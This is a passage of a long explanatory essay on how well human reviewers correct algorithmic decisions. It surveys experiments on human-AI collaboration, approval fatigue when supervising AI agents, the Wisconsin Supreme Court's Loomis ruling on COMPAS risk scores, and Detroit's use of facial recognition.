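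Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that illustrate the pattern. Across different tasks, participants used the same screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their involvement made the AI's answers worse. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone, and using the AI raised this to 90%, better than either alone.

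The break-even rule from the previous section gives the same threshold for both tasks, because the AI was equally accurate in both. To break even, people had to be about 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. They passed this threshold in the bird task but not in the hotel review task. An agency therefore needs to know how good its staff are at the task, as well as the algorithm's error rate, to tell whether review will help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, though they did not test this.

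This is better news for reviewers than we would expect from Green's account, at least where the algorithm is weak and the staff are capable. It also makes a weak algorithm easier to defend, as in the earlier example of the agency with a 20% error rate.

The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and algorithms together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination seemed to do slightly better (+0.19), but that estimate rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The government algorithms in Green's collection mostly inform decisions, so the figure for choosing among options is the relevant one.

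These averages combine experiments that differed greatly. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online for small payments, and some experimenters judged accuracy on as few as 15 images. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that researchers may have chosen to study arrangements unlike those in real workplaces. The averages are poor evidence of how a particular combination will perform, but they are a reason to test it before using it.

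Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, code or images. People working with AI showed an average gain of 0.53 over people alone, and an average loss of 0.35 against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The second figure is based on a small part of the evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. AI agents also did the searching and reading, and extracted the numbers from 420 papers. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Still, the new studies hardly overlap with the old ones, and errors in the automated reading would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern by chance. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this is not good evidence that people have become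 worse at working with AI.

### What happens when the output is wrong

An average score does not separate corrections from false overrides. For that, experimenters have to plant errors and watch what people do with them.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases each. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. An invented AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Participants could confirm its rating or change it to high, medium or low.

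Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong rating, but only 58 gave the rating that the witnesses supported. The other 67 must have chosen "medium". They had noticed that something was wrong, or at least hesitated, but were unwilling to contradict the machine outright. An agency that counted overrides would have recorded 125, fewer than half of which produced the right answer. The worked example in the previous section allowed only two answers, so every override of a wrong output corrected it. Many real risk scales have a middle category that a doubtful reviewer can choose instead.

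The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and each saw a single wrong rating. Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. They cite a report that officials there disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. They find it puzzling that officials comply so often when their own participants showed independence. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the officials' rate covers all of RisCanvi's ratings, including the correct ones, while the 25 participants were those who accepted a wrong rating.

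Errors can do more harm in work that people do every day under a machine's guidance. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lyell and colleagues of electronic prescribing. When the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for a patient, prescribing errors rose by 56.9%.

People also follow an algorithm's outputs unevenly. In an experiment on predicting reoffending, Green and Yiling Chen varied the defendant's race. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants were more likely to follow the algorithm when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. A reviewer who did this could leave the total number of errors unchanged and still make the decisions less fair, because the corrections would go mainly to one group.

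### A warning about discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist an algorithm they knew to be discriminatory (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). About 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment on simulated hiring and lending, in which the applicants were 528 members of the public. They spent five minutes adding up numbers, to represent work, and played a game in which they received money and decided how much of it to return, to represent repaying a loan. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues used the results to train two kinds of algorithm. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality,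 while the "generic" kind took account of both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less.

Each professional then chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no algorithm, 474 had a fair one and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told people which kind they had, and warned those with the generic algorithm that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those people were still as likely to follow their algorithm's advice as people with the fair algorithm were, and the advice made them less likely to choose women and Italians.

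The fair algorithm reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before the experiment, German and Italian professionals had tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality. They could override the algorithm to suit those preferences, so making it fair was not enough to remove the bias.

The researchers paid the professionals according to how many sums a chosen applicant had completed, or how much money a chosen borrower had returned, and paid nothing for fairness. In the researchers' own checks, the generic algorithms were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones 84.5%, although the researchers had no separate data to confirm this. A professional who followed the generic algorithm may therefore have made a sensible choice. The experiment is good evidence that people will not override a discriminatory algorithm when their pay gives them no reason to, but much weaker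 evidence that they cannot recognise discrimination.

Interviews with 13 of the participants were consistent with this. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and the right intentions. The professionals in this experiment had the power, and the researchers had given them the relevant warning. They seem to have lacked a reason to act on it, and more training in how algorithms work would not have given them one.

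### Judging before seeing the output

Green suggests that agencies could ask people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's output, so that the output doesn't act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Agudo and colleagues tested this with two groups. One group gave its own verdict and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating, while the other responded to the rating first and then gave its verdict. In a second experiment, 260 people each judged nine cases, three of which had a wrong rating.

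| When the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own verdict (first experiment) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right when confirming or changing the rating (first experiment) | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Right when confirming or changing all three ratings (second experiment) | 31.3% | 29.5% |

Judging first improved people's own verdicts by 29 percentage points, but most of the benefit disappeared when they saw the wrong rating. At least 17 of the 49 people who had reached the right verdict by themselves moved away from it. The remaining nine-point difference in the first experiment could be due to chance, although a sample of 150 is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The larger second experiment found a difference of less than two points.

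Judging a case before seeing the AI's ratings may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 35.1% of those who judged first gave correct verdicts in both of the cases the AI had rated correctly, compared with 63.2% of those who saw its ratings first. This difference disappeared in the second experiment, which used a finer scale for the verdicts, so it may have resulted from the first experiment's design.

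Other studies have found that people do better when they answer before seeing an algorithm's suggestion. Agudo and colleagues report that Green and Chen asked people to estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made an estimate first and revised it after seeing the algorithm's. They were less accurate when they saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered first were less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but some still did.

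The order of the steps matters, but an agency that adopts this remedy should also keep the first judgement rather than let the reviewer overwrite it. Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest that a person should decide first, the AI should then give a second opinion, and someone else should examine any disagreement. This takes more staff time, which agencies often buy algorithms to save. However, it would produce a record of where the algorithm and an independent person disagree, which someone looking for faults in the algorithm could use.

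### Feedback, explanations and a division of labour

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 meta-analysis makes people look worse than they are. They reviewed its 74 papers and found that a typical experiment had one session of 30 trials and no practice. In most experiments, participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they had no way to find out when to trust the AI.

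Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than whichever of the two performed best alone (0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its outputs, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, although the margin of error for the gain still included zero.

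A plausible reason is that an explanation makes an output more persuasive whether or not the output is right, and only someone who later learns the answer can tell when to discount it. But none of the experimenters gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others in the same study. The studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

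Feedback is also harder to provide outside an experiment. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan, and a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. The remedy therefore looks most promising for reviewers who soon find out the correct answer, such as doctors who receive a test result the next day.

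Evidence on explanations alone is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This does not show that people override the right outputs, because explanations could produce the same gains by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are.

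Another approach is to give the person only some of the decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of possible answers, with a chosen probability that the set contains the correct one. If the set contains one answer, the machine decides. If it contains several, a person picks from them. For certain tasks, this restriction made the combined decisions more accurate. The 2024 meta-analysis had only three experiments on dividing the work, and their results were inconclusive. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, even compared with the better of the person or machine working alone, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference. A human-in-the-loop mandate could rule out this approach, because the machine decides the clear cases alone.

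### Skills that fade between experiments

A single session also cannot reveal the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite an observational study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After several centres introduced AI to help find these growths, doctors working without it found at least one in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study could not rule out that they made less effort or examined different patients.

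Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how an organisation might respond to a better automated checker. As the checker improves, staff practice seems less worth paying for. In their invented example, an organisation with a very good checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for an organisation with a less informative one. But the first organisation has stopped paying for routine practice, so when the checkers fail, its staff at first catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at the other organisation. The gap narrows quickly once training resumes. The model shows how a sensible manager might foresee the loss of skill and still choose to let it happen.

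Regulators in some older industries make that choice for the manager. American nuclear rules require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to remain on active duty. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. An agency could similarly require its reviewers to decide a certain number of cases without the algorithm. It would also need to test whether this practice keeps them able to find errors.

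### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as changing files and running code. Many agents stop to ask the user for permission, which makes the user a new kind of reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the repeated requests produce "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

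Programmers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts. They may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes automated tests. Some feel so distant from the code that they struggle to fix even simple problems. Much of this evidence comes from interviews and users' own accounts, so it shows that the problem exists but not how many bad actions people let through. An approval rate alone would not measure that either, as with the Spanish police who used VioGén.

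Unlike an official reviewing a benefit claim, these users chose the tool, want the task finished and may be the first to suffer if it goes wrong. One would therefore expect them to be more careful than an employee with a quota. If they tire of checking anyway, self-interest does little to protect against fatigue.

Developers have tried to make the requests more manageable. Mitchell and colleagues describe the AI company Anthropic as emphasising control through instructions collected at the start, after which the agent returns to the user when needed. This should reduce interruptions, but it relies on the agent to detect when it needs help, so Bainbridge's question of who will notice when the alarm fails still applies. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and displays that help users catch up with what the agent has done. They want employers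 to teach staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them and protect their skills. These proposals are sensible and based on research into older forms of automation, but their effects on how many bad actions users approve have not been measured.

Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers can use people's reactions to an agent to train later versions. If tired users approve bad actions, this training may teach the next version to repeat them. A record of careless approvals would then be worse for repairing the agent than no record.

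### Does the power to override make people accept a worse algorithm?

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people tended to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2018, they reported that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Sele and Chugunova (2024) describe both results in *Putting a human in the loop* and base their own experiment on the task used in the 2018 study.

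The 2018 result can support either side. Participants chose between using the algorithm and forecasting by themselves. If the algorithm was better than they were, having a little control led them to use a better tool, as Woods would hope. Green would worry that the same control could lead them to use a bad one. To distinguish between these possibilities, an experimenter has to vary the quality of the algorithm as well as participants' power to change its output.

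Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. Before each block of five students, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the estimates so that the two never differed by more than two percentiles.

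Participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's. For 108 of them, the estimate they received became their answer, while the other 184 could adjust it first. Those who could not adjust the estimate chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust it raised this by seven percentage points. Participants in the second group could also adjust the other person's estimates, so they were not choosing the algorithm because it was the only source they could correct. Something about being able to supervise made the algorithm in particular more attractive.

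The adjustments made the answers slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Yet people who could adjust rated their confidence in their answers at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not. This is a small version of the false security that Green describes.

Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping them, but they were less likely to change the worst ones. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others, and by a smaller amount. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an "emergency brake". That seems a little harsh, because participants saw only the facts that the model had used. A reviewer with only those facts would not expect a student to do far better than they suggested. A teacher who had taught the student might have corrected the estimate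 more accurately.

This is the most direct test of legitimisation among these experiments, but it tests only part of the idea. It measured whether people would choose an algorithm over an equally accurate person more often if they could adjust the result, so it cannot show that the power to override makes people accept a worse algorithm. The participants were also choosing a source for their own predictions, while officials buy systems that decide other people's cases. Nobody asked the American students whether they found the arrangement acceptable.

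Some researchers have studied the people affected by these systems and the wider public. In-Mind's review article *Human oversight of AI* finds strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to see AI used, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks. People may believe the system offers correction, explanation or accountability even when the reviewer cannot change the result and understands it no better than they do.

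There is fair evidence that having a reviewer makes people more willing to accept algorithms in general, but little evidence that it makes them accept one they know is bad. Neither effect would show that review keeps a weak algorithm in use. None of these researchers observed whether an agency repaired its algorithm. In the override experiments, they usually held the algorithm fixed because they wanted to measure the people, and participants could not improve it or send it back.

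An experiment could test more directly whether review keeps a flawed algorithm in use. Each participant would run an imaginary agency, learn that its algorithm makes a particular mistake, and decide how much of a budget to spend on fixing it. Half the agencies would have reviewers. Participants with reviewers might reasonably spend less because the reviewers caught some of the errors. If they still spent less after learning that the reviewers caught almost none, the mere presence of reviewers would be reducing what people spend on fixing the algorithm.

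## COMPAS and the Wisconsin Supreme Court

The experimenters took their algorithms as given, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court could have rejected one. Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sent to prison, asked the court to stop judges from considering the kind of COMPAS risk score he had received when they sentence defendants. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote for a unanimous court that judges could keep considering these scores, subject to limits and written warnings. Her reasoning depended heavily on judges' freedom to disagree with the score.

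### How the score reached the judge

The company Northpointe, now called equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. Staff answer questions about a person using their criminal file and an interview. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) gives the number of questions as 137. The program turns the answers into raw scores and ranks each one from 1 to 10 against a comparison group, called a norm group. A 9 means that the person's raw score is higher than about 80% of the norm group's, not that the person has a 90% chance of reoffending.

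The report Loomis's judge received had three such scales, for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. According to Severson, the violence scale has five inputs: past violence, past failures to comply with supervision, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest can therefore get a high score for violence without ever having committed a violent offence, as Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges. According to Green, COMPAS predicts arrest within two years. Arrests depend partly on where the police look, so they are an imperfect measure of crime.

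Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still let the judge consider the dismissed charges. The corrections department prepared a background report for the sentencing and attached Loomis's COMPAS results, which were high on all three scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

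The prosecutor urged the judge to use the COMPAS scores for the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

### Three claims about due process

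Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis first claimed a right to accurate information. He could not check how the formula had reached his scores because Northpointe treats its weights as a trade secret. Bradley replied that he could see the scores, dispute them with other evidence, and check a list of 21 questions and answers that included his 12 previous arrests. This only partly answers his claim, because checking the list lets a defendant correct a wrong number of arrests but not discover that the program gives arrests too much weight.

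Bradley also distinguished the case from *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a confidential report that the defence never saw. Loomis and his judge had seen the same copy of the assessment, so the judge knew no more about the formula than Loomis did. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that a judge would not know whether COMPAS was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Without that information, a judge is poorly placed to decide when to override COMPAS.

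Loomis's second claim was that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence, because it predicts the behaviour of groups, as an insurer does when it prices policies for drivers. Bradley agreed that a sentence determined by the score might be unconstitutional, but thought that a judge who weighed the score with other facts could still treat the defendant as an individual. She noted that the corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and she expected judges to use similar discretion. By the break-even rule, those overrides would reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them were right, and Bradley cites no evidence about how many are.

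The third claim concerned gender. Loomis believed COMPAS counted being male against him, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The two sides disagreed about how the formula worked because it was secret. Bradley held that accounting for gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on gender.

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections could have supplied part of the answer. Six months before the ruling, its memo to staff, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), announced new norm groups that compared men only with men and women only with women. This fits the state's account. It also means that if women reoffend less often than men, a woman with a score of 8 is probably a lower risk than a man with the same score. A judge who did not know about the separate groups could easily assume that the two posed equal risk.

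Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on its history and accuracy, but the court refused over her objection. She thought the company's financial interest was a reason to read the brief sceptically, not to reject it.

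### Limits and warnings

Under the ruling, judges may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

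These uses are hard to separate because, when a judge decides that an offender is too dangerous to supervise in the community, the usual alternative is prison. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' own training slides, *COMPAS*, list an "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not, yet Loomis's judge had cited COMPAS when he ruled out probation.

Bradley also required every background report with a COMPAS assessment to state these limits and carry five warnings:

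- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
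- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

A judge may take these warnings as reasons to give the score less weight, but can't tell from them how much less. The warning about race is especially hard to act on. Judges may not base a sentence on race, so they cannot lower a Black defendant's score by a point. They can give less weight to everyone's scores, but only the company or the state can correct the imbalance in the tool.

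Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. An appeal court could then have checked their reasoning, but the explanation might still have been wrong. Abrahamson herself described a New York study as having found "71% accuracy", but the New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services had reported an AUC of 0.71. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, rather than the share of predictions that were correct. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

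### Would the sentence have been the same?

At a later hearing, the trial judge said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without seeing the score, and that he had used it only to confirm what the other evidence suggested. Bradley accepted this and concluded that the judge had given COMPAS little or no weight.

The judge was defending his own decision, and people do not always notice how much an algorithm has influenced them. But he may well have been right, because he had plenty of other evidence. Loomis had gone back into custody at least five times while on parole, and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

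Green argues that the court's reasoning is circular, because it wanted judges to use risk scores without letting the scores alter their decisions. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and in that case the court should have examined its quality more closely. There is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentences.

The court thought a score could be one factor among several. Using it this way is not circular. Suppose two defendants committed the same crime and have the same record, but one scores 3 and the other 9. A judge who always gives them the same sentence is not using the score. If the judge gives the first probation and sends the second to prison, the score accounts for the difference, even though it would not have been enough by itself.

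It is less clear that the ruling permits it. A "determinative" factor could be enough by itself, or it could be any factor that changes the outcome. The requirement of independent support is also ambiguous. The same facts can usually justify a range of sentences, so a score could help a judge choose within that range, and the other factors would still support the sentence. If Bradley meant this, her rule is coherent and Green's objection is too broad. But Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, by which she meant depend on it. The judge who imprisoned the second defendant because of the 9 seems to have depended on the score.

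Green's argument is stronger on the finding about Loomis's own sentence. Bradley treated the score's lack of effect as evidence that the judge had used it properly. This goes further than finding that a mistake made no difference in one case, which a court can reasonably do. A sentence would therefore be harder to defend legally if the judge let the score change it than if the judge read the score and ignored it.

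The Indiana Supreme Court had drawn a clearer line in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), which Bradley quotes. It encouraged judges to use risk assessments when deciding how a person should serve a sentence, but not when deciding how long it should be. A score can then affect drug testing or electronic monitoring, for example, without lengthening the sentence. This gives the score a use, which answers half of Green's objection, but someone who has to wear an electronic tag because of a bad score still loses some freedom. Like Wisconsin's court, the Indiana court left trial judges to decide how much weight the tools should appropriately get.

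### Accuracy and race

Evidence available in 2016 suggested that COMPAS was better than guessing but not especially accurate. In 2007, researchers advising California's corrections department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found that the scale for general reoffending reached the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. Abrahamson also cites a 2014 study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS.

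Seven weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so, Bruce Murphy reports in Urban Milwaukee. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been labelled low-risk.

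Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing mainly that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. That is also a reasonable test of fairness, since a judge wants to know what a score implies about the person in court. Researchers soon showed that the two tests conflict whenever one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending and the predictions are imperfect.

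The invented figures below show why. In both groups, 60% of people rated high and 20% of those rated low reoffend, so a given rating means the same thing for either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 440 | 360 |
| People with a high rating | 600 | 400 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high rating | 240 of 560 (43%) | 160 of 640 (25%) |
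| Reoffenders with a low rating | 80 of 440 (18%) | 120 of 360 (33%) |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are much more likely to get a high rating than those in group B. To equalise these error rates, the designer would have to let the same rating correspond to different reoffending rates in the two groups. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both be right about the numbers and still disagree about whether COMPAS was fair.

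Not every fault follows from the arithmetic. Bradley also cites studies in which COMPAS predicted reoffending better for white offenders than for Black ones, and a better tool might narrow that gap. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the recorded rates are misleading. A judge with a single case file cannot correct either problem. The choice between the two tests of fairness also has to be made before any defendant is scored, which supports Green's view that somebody should be accountable for the tool itself.

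### When judges depart from the score

Judges in other states have had similar freedom. Green cites field studies by Stevenson on Kentucky, by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia, and by Albright, among others. In several places, judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, so more people stayed in jail than if judges had followed the tools. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, and racial gaps in pretrial detention grew after courts adopted the tools. Citing Stevenson, Green notes that judges' use of a tool can change over time, so an early evaluation may not hold for long.

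Green reports the direction of these effects but not their size. The findings are good reason to doubt the Wisconsin court's apparent hope that judges' discretion will cancel out a tool's racial bias. They are weaker evidence that the individual overrides were wrong, because two people with the same score may face different charges, and a judge may know about something that is not among the tool's inputs, such as a threat to a witness.

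Courts never learn which detained people would have committed no crime if released, but a crime by someone they released may be in the newspaper the next day. So a judge who wants to avoid visible mistakes will override recommendations to release more readily than recommendations to detain, whatever the quality of the tool.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) used Wisconsin corrections data and found that people with higher COMPAS risk levels were more likely to return to prison but did not, on average, receive longer sentences. Low risk was associated with more time in prison. She concludes that judges deviate from the risk levels, either because they balance other aims or because they make mistakes.

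The absence of a relationship is also roughly what one would expect if judges obey the ruling, which forbids them to use the score to set the severity of a sentence. Another possible reason is that some people commit very serious crimes but are unlikely to commit another. The thesis therefore offers little support for the fear that COMPAS determines prison terms in Wisconsin, though an average could hide its influence in close cases.

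### What happened to COMPAS

Wisconsin had begun to adjust COMPAS before the court ruled. In the January 2016 memo, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections replaced the national norm groups with groups drawn from its own assessments. The department and the counties had completed more than 250,000 assessments in four years, and the largest new group contained 76,776 of them. When Bradley wrote the required warning about a "national sample", it was accurate for Loomis, whom the judge had sentenced in 2013, but already out of date for new assessments.

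This was a modest repair. Norming changes the group against which the program ranks a person, whereas validation tests whether people with high scores reoffend more often than people with low ones. The department said that the new groups would increase validity, and attributed the change to its own quality control programme and the amount of data it had collected. The department did not mention Loomis, judges or overrides.

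Bradley wrote that places using such tools must be able to maintain them and monitor their accuracy, but she neither ordered Wisconsin to carry out a validation study nor set a deadline for one. Her opinion gives the state a small incentive by allowing it to remove the warning about validation once it has completed a study. No Wisconsin study seems to have appeared since, although the department may have done one without publishing it. Loudermilk Bhatia was still calling for rigorous external validation in 2024.

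Her own finding that risk levels correlate with returns to prison is encouraging, but it cannot fill the gap because the department uses those levels to decide how closely to supervise people and how to respond when they break the rules. Someone with a high score may therefore go back to prison partly because officers were watching more closely.

Wisconsin still uses COMPAS. According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), staff completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025, and the department spent $1,156,321 on the software from one budget line. Staff also use the software to help manage the background reports that go to judges. On its website, the department calls accurate risk assessment the cornerstone of effective supervision.

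The court's reliance on judges' discretion may have had little to do with this apparent entrenchment. Loomis challenged only the use of the risk scores at sentencing. If he had won, the department could still have used COMPAS for supervision and treatment, its intended purposes according to Northpointe's design. Wisconsin had also neglected validation without a favourable ruling. When the Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument* appeared, the department had not validated the tool it covered, an older one called the DOC 502, since 1984.

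There is better evidence that the ruling helped legitimise COMPAS. The developer, equivant, announced the result in a piece titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, and stated in the subtitle that the court "Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The company quoted the condition that judges observe the court's limits and cautions, and explained that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence. The ruling was still a very useful endorsement for the company, although the justices had expressly declined to judge the scientific reliability of the research on COMPAS.

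Some agencies elsewhere have tested COMPAS again. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which uses it to assign people to security levels, commissioned a validation study in 2020 and later a second one, which Severson completed in draft in January 2026. He says the second study was done because the jail and its population had changed and because such checks are usually repeated on a timetable. The study tests whether COMPAS predicts misconduct in jail, so it cannot show whether COMPAS predicts reoffending after release.

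Staff at the jail may override COMPAS for any of 14 approved reasons, and did so in about 4.8% of cases. An agency looking for faults in the tool could start with those cases. Severson left them out of his main analysis because the jail had not followed the tool's recommendation, a sensible choice for measuring the tool alone. He did not examine the overrides separately, partly because their rate fell within national guidelines and partly because the jail's housing records lacked detail.

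## Facial recognition and police review in Detroit

Police searching for an unknown face may have little except the picture, whereas a Wisconsin judge reads a COMPAS score alongside a file about the defendant. Whoever checks a facial recognition match therefore has to find other evidence. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from suburban Farmington Hills, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop he had last visited in 2014. By the time of the arrest, at least eight people had handled the match or something based on it.

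### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Michael King, a biometrics researcher, explains how such a search works in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), which he wrote for Williams's lawyers. An officer submits a probe image, which is a picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face and turns its features into a template, a mathematical description. It compares this template with those of the photos in a database, scores each comparison for similarity, and lists the highest-scoring photos first.

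The score is not the probability that two photos show the same person, and the score that counts as a match varies between programs. An agency can set a threshold so that the software lists only photos scoring above it. The Michigan State Police, who ran the search for Detroit, seem to have chosen a fixed number of results instead, however low the scores. They used two programs, made by Rank One and NEC, to search about 49 million photos, mostly from driving licences and arrests. Each program returned either 243 photos or none.

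Nearly everyone on a candidate list from a facial recognition search is the wrong person, and everyone is if the database has no photo of the culprit. In *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), taken for Williams's lawsuit, the state police analyst who ran the search said she compared each photo with the probe image, looking at details of the eyes, nose, mouth and ears. She said the right person would usually be in the top 25 if the probe image was clear, but she typically went up to 150 if it was poor. With a poor image, she therefore had more candidates to consider and less detail to help her rule them out.

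Coulson wrote a report only when a comparison produced a lead, so there were no reports on the candidates she rejected. She objected when Williams's lawyer said the search had "identified" his client. In her view, the search had produced an investigative lead, and the Detroit police were responsible for checking whether it was right.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

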